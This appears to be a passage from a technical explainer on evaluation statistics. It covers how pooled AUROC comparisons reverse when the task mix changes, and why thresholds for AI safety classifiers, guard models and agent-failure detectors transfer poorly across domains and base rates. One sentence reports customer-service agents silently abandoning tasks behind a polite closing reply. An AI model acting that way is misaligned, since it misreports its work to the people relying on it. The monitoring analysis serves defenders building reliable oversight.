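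### When a change of mixture reverses a comparison

AUC has a similar problem when researchers calculate it over several tasks at once. Each task acts as a group, so the pooled AUC also compares positives from one task with negatives from another. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) ask whether the better of two scoring methods stays ahead when the mix of tasks changes.

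Let q_g be the share of questions that come from task g, π_g the accuracy on that task, and π the overall accuracy. Let d_gh be the first method's lead in AUC when the correct answer comes from task g and the wrong one from task h. The decomposition of pooled AUC then gives

AUC₁ − AUC₂ = Σ_g Σ_h q_g q_h π_g (1 − π_h) d_gh / (π(1 − π)).

If one model beats another within every task, only the terms with g = h are guaranteed to be positive. The cross-task terms can be negative, and their weight grows as the tasks' shares of the mixture become more equal.

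An artificial score shows how far this can go. Number three tasks 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that half the answers in each are correct. Give each wrong answer a score of four times its task number, and each correct answer one point more:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Task 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Task 3 | 12 | 13 |

The AUC is 1 within every task. When a correct and an incorrect answer come from different tasks, the correct one ranks higher only if it comes from the higher-numbered task. An even mixture gives nine equally likely combinations of tasks, and the correct answer ranks higher in six of them, so the pooled AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. For any mixture it is 1/2 + 1/2 × Σ q_g², where q_g is task g's share of the mixture.

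A second score has an AUC of 0.71 within and between all tasks. Its AUC is lower than the first score's within each task and in every mixture of two tasks, where the first score's AUC is at least 0.75. But its AUC is higher when all three tasks are equally common. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of tasks, so a score that is better on every smaller combination of tasks can still be worse on the full set.

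They then looked for reversals in published data, using 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four benchmarks, with scores from 35 uncertainty methods. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics and trivia. In the half of the data set aside for confirmation, one method won within all four tasks in 239 of the 595 pairs of methods. In 66 of those 239 pairs, the other method won under some mixture of the tasks. A mixture of two tasks was enough to reveal every reversal, unlike in the artificial example.

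One pair of methods consists of the probability of the whole answer and a measure of how far sampled answers agree in meaning. Whole-answer probability led by at least 0.014 within each task and by 0.080 when the tasks were equally common, but trailed by 0.079 under another mixture. Starting from equal shares, moving about 17% of the questions between tasks was enough to put it behind by 0.01.

The count of 66 depends on the marking method. In the published labels for reading comprehension, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference word for word, so many answers that a reader would accept are marked wrong. In the half of the data used to search for reversals, 62 pairs with a winner in all four tasks reversed under some mixture. When the researchers applied the same mixtures to the other half, only 13 of those pairs still reversed under all three marking methods. They do not claim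 that reversals are common in general, and some of the mixtures may never occur in practice.

### What aligning the scores repairs, and what it discards

Movahhedrad and colleagues also tried replacing each score with its rank among the scores for the same task, so that every task has nearly the same score distribution. All 66 reversals disappeared. With exact alignment, the cross-task terms cancel and the numerator of the formula reduces to

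Σ_g q_g π_g (1 − π_g) d_gg,

which is positive for every mixture if the first method wins within every task. In the artificial example, all the correct answers now rank above all the wrong ones, and the pooled AUC rises from 0.67 to 1. Of the 595 pairs, 347 still had no single winner for all mixtures, mostly because each method was better on some of the tasks.

Alignment doesn't require knowing which answers were right, and it preserves the ranking within each task. But it discards the information that some tasks are harder than others. In the earlier example, two groups had base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and everyone's score was their group's base rate. The pooled AUC was 0.90, and alignment would reduce it to 0.50 by making all the scores equal.

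Aligned scores can be calibrated within each task only if the model is equally accurate on all tasks, because the average calibrated score on a task equals the model's accuracy on it. Recalibrating each task separately preserves the differences in difficulty but requires marked answers from every task. If users will only rank answers within a single task, the average of the within-task AUCs is a better summary than the pooled AUC, and neither alignment nor recalibration is necessary.

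Reversals were rarer for images. The researchers compared four confidence scores for one image classifier on photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score won on all four kinds of damage in the first part of the data, and all 15 winners stayed ahead under every mixture in the second part. When the damage was divided into 15 narrower types, one score won on every type in 14 comparisons. Ten of these winners stayed ahead under every mixture, one lost by at least 0.05 under some mixture, and the test was inconclusive for the other three.

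## Safety classifiers: one threshold across many domains

Some safety classifiers estimate the probability that a text is harmful or breaks a rule. Others estimate the probability that an AI agent failed at its task in a given run. Developers usually report a classifier's AUC, but an operator needs a threshold, and often picks one that gives a low false positive rate, such as 5%, on test data. Here the groups are domains, such as health privacy, financial regulation and a website's content rules. With a threshold chosen in one domain, a classifier can flag far too much or too little in another, even when its AUC is nearly the same in both.

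### A threshold transfers less well than a ranking

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (August 2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues audited detectors that check text against written rules in 20 domains. To run many tests with little compute, they built their own detector, a probe that classifies text using a language model's activations (the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text). They separately averaged the activations for some compliant texts and some violating ones, and scored each new text by its position along the line between the two averages. They then applied each domain's probe and threshold to every other domain, which gave 380 ordered pairs of domains.

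| | Same domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| FPR at a threshold set for 5% | 5% | 7% (median) |
| The same, 95th percentile of pairs | | 26% to 31% |

The AUC was at least 0.79 in every pair. But in the worst 5% of pairs, a threshold that was meant to flag 5% of compliant texts instead flagged more than 26%.

A fairly small shift in scores can do this. Suppose the scores of compliant and violating texts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 2.33 apart, which gives an AUC of 0.95. The table shows the effect of keeping the old threshold in a new domain where every score is one standard deviation higher or lower.

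| Scores in the new domain | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.95 | 75% | 5% |
| All higher by 1 | 0.95 | 95% | 26% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.95 | 37% | 0.4% |

The AUC stays the same because the shift does not change the order of the scores within the domain.

The probe's ranking may have transferred well because the probe hardly uses the rules. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from each case and rebuilt the probe, its AUC was 0.955. They also wrote a test set in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the answer, and the AUC on that set was about 0.5. The probe seems to detect scenarios that sound like violations in general. Its high AUC in 20 domains is therefore weak evidence that it can apply a particular domain's rules.

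### Guard models at their own thresholds

Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. On the regulatory cases, the guard model Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.908 but an F1 of only 0.158 at its own threshold, because it flagged few of the violations. It was trained on harmful content, and a company that keeps customer records for too long may not look harmful in that sense. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs of cases per domain raised the F1 to 0.766, and using all available labels raised it to 0.804.

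Half of the cases were violations, so flagging everything would give a baseline F1 of 0.667. Most of the rise from 0.158 could have come from flagging more cases, and only the part above 0.667 required a useful ranking. A smaller guard, Llama Guard 3, had an AUC of 0.749 and reached an F1 of 0.580 with all the labels, which is worse than flagging everything.

Guards can also miss kinds of harmful content that their developers did not plan for. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose language models on public safety benchmarks. The guards raised fewer false alarms on average, but ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items. Some guards are also poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard had a high AUPRC on safety benchmarks but a much higher ECE than the best-calibrated guard, whose average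 ECE was 0.0875.

An operator can fine-tune a threshold only if the scores vary enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. Limiting its FPR to 1% cut its TPR to about a tenth of what it had been. The scores of a guard that gave its verdict directly were spread widely enough for an operator to adjust the threshold. Its ECE was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

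### Threshold shift and ranking collapse

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail in a new domain. In *threshold shift*, the scores move but positives still rank above negatives, so a new threshold solves the problem. In *ranking collapse*, the classifier no longer ranks positives above negatives, and neither a new threshold nor recalibration with an increasing function can fix this.

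Their own results, from November 2026, are an example of ranking collapse. They trained probes to detect unsafe requests using the activations of two models that answer questions about images. An unsafe request might ask how to serve a dish when the photograph shows spoiled food. Thresholds set for an FPR of 5% on one benchmark gave FPRs of up to 79.5% on another.

Threshold shift alone does not explain this result, because the probes also separated unsafe from harmless requests poorly on the new benchmark, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.67. Resetting the thresholds on harmless cases from that benchmark brought the FPR back to between 4.2% and 5.1%, which was guaranteed because the researchers measured it on the same cases. The probes then caught only 6% to 14% of the unsafe requests, while flagging at random would catch 5%. Choosing the threshold with the test labels raised this to at most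 15%.

Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89% of unsafe requests at the same target FPR. The top of that range is too high because many photographs appeared in both the training and test sets. When the sets shared no photographs, these probes caught 30% to 41%, still far more than the transferred probes.

The likely cause is that the probes learned about the photographs in one benchmark rather than about danger in general. In one of the two benchmarks, each photograph has the same label whatever the user asks, so a probe can do well without using the request. Zhang and colleagues point out that a probe trained on one benchmark's images won't necessarily rank the hazards in another correctly.

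The same classifier can have both failures. The compliance probe had threshold shift between regulatory domains, and its ranking did not transfer between regulatory cases and harmful content. Built from compliance data alone, it had an average AUC of 0.55 on seven safety benchmarks. Built from safety data alone, it averaged 0.48 on four compliance datasets. The second average combines an AUC of 0.78 on the main dataset with AUCs of about 0.3 on questions about finance and law, where the probe tended to rank violations below compliant answers.

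A less obvious change can also sharply lower AUC. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested detectors that flag failed runs by customer service agents, with a language model playing the customer. A detector that compared the agent's text with text from successful runs had an AUC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but 0.547 when a different model did. Both figures are rough because the two sets of runs contained only 21 and 13 successes.

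An operator needs labelled positives and negatives from the new domain to tell the two failures apart. With only harmless cases, the operator could restore an FPR of 5% and not notice that the classifier now misses almost all harmful ones.

### Recalibrating on the old domain does not fix the threshold

Recalibrating the scores before choosing a threshold does not prevent threshold shift if the recalibration function is strictly increasing and fitted only on the old domain. The threshold for a 5% FPR moves with the scores, so it flags the same cases as before in both domains.

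In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tried several versions of this with seven models that judge whether images and accompanying text are safe. They used the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score and fitted the recalibration on one benchmark.

| Recalibrated score | ECE, same benchmark | ECE, other benchmark |
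|---|---|---|
| From the best combination of prompt and recalibration method | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Averaged over 15 prompts | 0.049 | 0.097 |

A threshold set for a 5% FPR on the first benchmark averaged a 16% to 17% FPR on the second without recalibration, and 17% to 20% with it. The two versions differ because the researchers also changed how they chose the prompts. The share of unsafe cases was similar in the two benchmarks (38% and 43%), so the change in base rate is unlikely to explain much of the rise in ECE.

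A threshold can fail even within one domain. Weng and colleagues reworded the prompt in 15 ways without changing the task, and the score for a given input varied with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 on average. They also cite Hu's finding that paraphrasing the policy in a moderator's prompt could change the moderator's false positive rate by up to 48 percentage points. An operator who edits the prompt should therefore recheck the threshold.

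A threshold that produces no false alarms in testing can still produce many on new kinds of task. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold for a guard that flags AI agents' replies by text similarity. At that threshold, the guard flagged none of the 192 legitimate calibration replies from either of two models. On new kinds of legitimate task, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%). Zero false alarms in 192 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so chance does not explain the increase.

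### When only the base rate changes

Developers often test safety classifiers on data in which about half the cases are harmful, but real traffic may contain very few harmful cases. Suppose the base rate changes but the distribution of scores stays the same among harmful cases and among harmless ones. This is label shift, which can also cause gaps between patient groups. The table shows 10,000 cases in each setting for a classifier that gives only two scores.

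| | Test set: harmful | Test set: harmless | Traffic: harmful | Traffic: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 | 4,500 | 500 | 90 | 990 |
| Score 0.1 | 500 | 4,500 | 10 | 8,910 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 9,900 |

If the operator flags every case with a score of 0.9, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 10% in both settings. The AUC is also 0.90 in both. But precision falls from 90% in the first setting to 8.3% in the second (90 of 1,080 flagged cases), so a case with a score of 0.9 there has a 0.083 probability of being positive.

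Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, gives the standard correction, which he credits to Saerens and colleagues. If the scores are calibrated at a base rate of p and the new base rate is q, the correction multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)].

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. If the share of harmful cases is p = 0.5 in the original data and q = 0.01 in the new domain, the odds become 9 × (1/99) = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083. To flag cases with at least a 50% chance of being harmful in the new domain, an operator needs a threshold of 0.99 on the original score.

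The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate but no labels for individual cases. It is valid only under label shift, in which case the corrected scores in the new domain should average to q. A different average can show that the assumption fails. In the table, the scores do average to q, because only 10.8% of the traffic scores 0.9. If half of the traffic scored 0.9, the corrected scores would average about 0.042, four times the known base rate of 0.01.

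Knowing the base rate would not be enough to correct the scores in that case. Changing 0.9 to 0.018 and 0.1 to 0.002 gives the right average, but so does changing both scores to 0.01. Tasche stresses that recalibrating to a known base rate without labels has no unique solution, so the analyst has to make an assumption about what changed. Under covariate shift, for example, the probability of a positive label given the features stays the same, so adjusting a score that already equals this probability would make it wrong.

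About half the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful. Fitting one temperature for each general-purpose model reduced its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the new scores are calibrated for that mixture. A platform with much less harmful content would still need to correct them.

The best classifier also depends on the base rate, π. Hu measures the loss per case as (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (1 − TPR), where λ is how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B flags 19% of harmless items and misses 9% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flags 10% of harmless items and misses 54% of harmful ones. For any fixed λ, OLMo-2-7B therefore has the lower loss only when harmful items are rare enough.

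| | Half harmful, λ = 1 | 5% harmful, λ = 1 | 5% harmful, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Flag nothing | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Hu concludes that OLMo is preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful. At those rates, OLMo beats Qwen if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, but flagging nothing would beat both. Hu also compares the models only at their default thresholds. An operator with access to Qwen's scores could raise its threshold before deciding whether to switch models.

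### Precision when failures are rare

In Naagarajan and Streif's study, agents handling airline bookings and retail orders sometimes stopped before finishing a task, with no error message and a polite closing reply. The main detector combines three signals: how far the agent's activations are from those in successful runs, how far its text is from the text of those runs, and whether a tool returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold using only successful runs.

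In the test data, 144 of 165 runs had failed, so almost any flag was right. To estimate precision at other failure rates, Naagarajan and Streif used

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

| Share of runs that fail | Precision at 10% FPR (TPR 63%) | Precision at 5% FPR (TPR 58%) |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (test data) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, the detector at a 10% FPR catches 63 of the 100 failures and raises 990 false alarms. A flagged run is still six times as likely to be a failure as an average run. The detector is therefore useful for deciding which runs people should review first, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend, but not for stopping runs automatically.

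The precision estimates are uncertain because there were only 21 successful runs. The 10% threshold flagged two of them, so the FPR on new runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. At a failure rate of 1%, precision would then fall between roughly 0.35 and 0.02. For half of the flags to be correct at that failure rate, a detector with a TPR of 60% would need an FPR of about 0.6%, and confirming a rate that low would take many hundreds of successful runs.

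### One threshold on recalibrated scores, or one per domain

An operator with several domains can recalibrate the scores in each domain and use one threshold for all of them, or choose a separate threshold for each domain so that they all have the same FPR. These policies have different effects even if the operator carries them out perfectly.

Suppose an operator uses the classifier with two scores on two forums, where 1% and 20% of posts are harmful. Flagging posts with an original score of 0.9 gives an FPR of 10% on both forums, but a flagged post has an 8% chance of being harmful on the first and a 69% chance on the second. With a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores, the operator flags nothing on the first forum and the same posts as before on the second. Both forums now require the same probability of harm before a post is flagged, but the FPR is 0% on the first and 10% on the second.

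If a false alarm is equally harmful in every domain, and so is a miss, one threshold on calibrated scores minimizes the total harm from errors. Separate thresholds for each domain suit an operator who has promised to block no more than, say, 1% of harmless posts in any domain. But they can waste reviewers' time where harm is very rare. If one case in 1,000 is harmful and the false positive rate is 5%, precision cannot exceed 2%, even if the classifier catches every harmful case.

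| Method | What it equalises | Labelled data needed from each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate, then use one threshold | The probability at which a case is flagged | Positives and negatives across the range of scores |
| Correct for the base rate, then use one threshold | The same, if only the base rate differs | An estimate of the base rate |
| Set a separate threshold for a target FPR | The FPR | Negatives only |
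| Retrain the classifier | Neither, but it can restore a collapsed ranking | Enough positives and negatives for training |

Negatives are usually easy to find. Estimating an FPR of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 450 negatives, and estimating one of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR using 264 to 343 harmless cases, and the FPRs on new cases from the same benchmark ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%.

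When positives are rare, an operator can set the threshold for an approximate FPR without labels. If 1% of traffic is harmful and the threshold flags 5% of all traffic, the FPR must be between 4.0% and 5.1%, whatever the TPR. The flag rate does not measure how many harmful cases the classifier catches.

Full recalibration requires more labelling because it needs positive cases. At a base rate of 1%, an operator would have to label about 10,000 random cases to find 100 harmful ones. Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring cases reduces the work, provided that the operator weights the cases to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the observed frequencies. The same labels can be used to estimate the AUC in the new domain. If the AUC is close to 0.5, the operator should use the labels to retrain the classifier instead of adjusting its scores or threshold.
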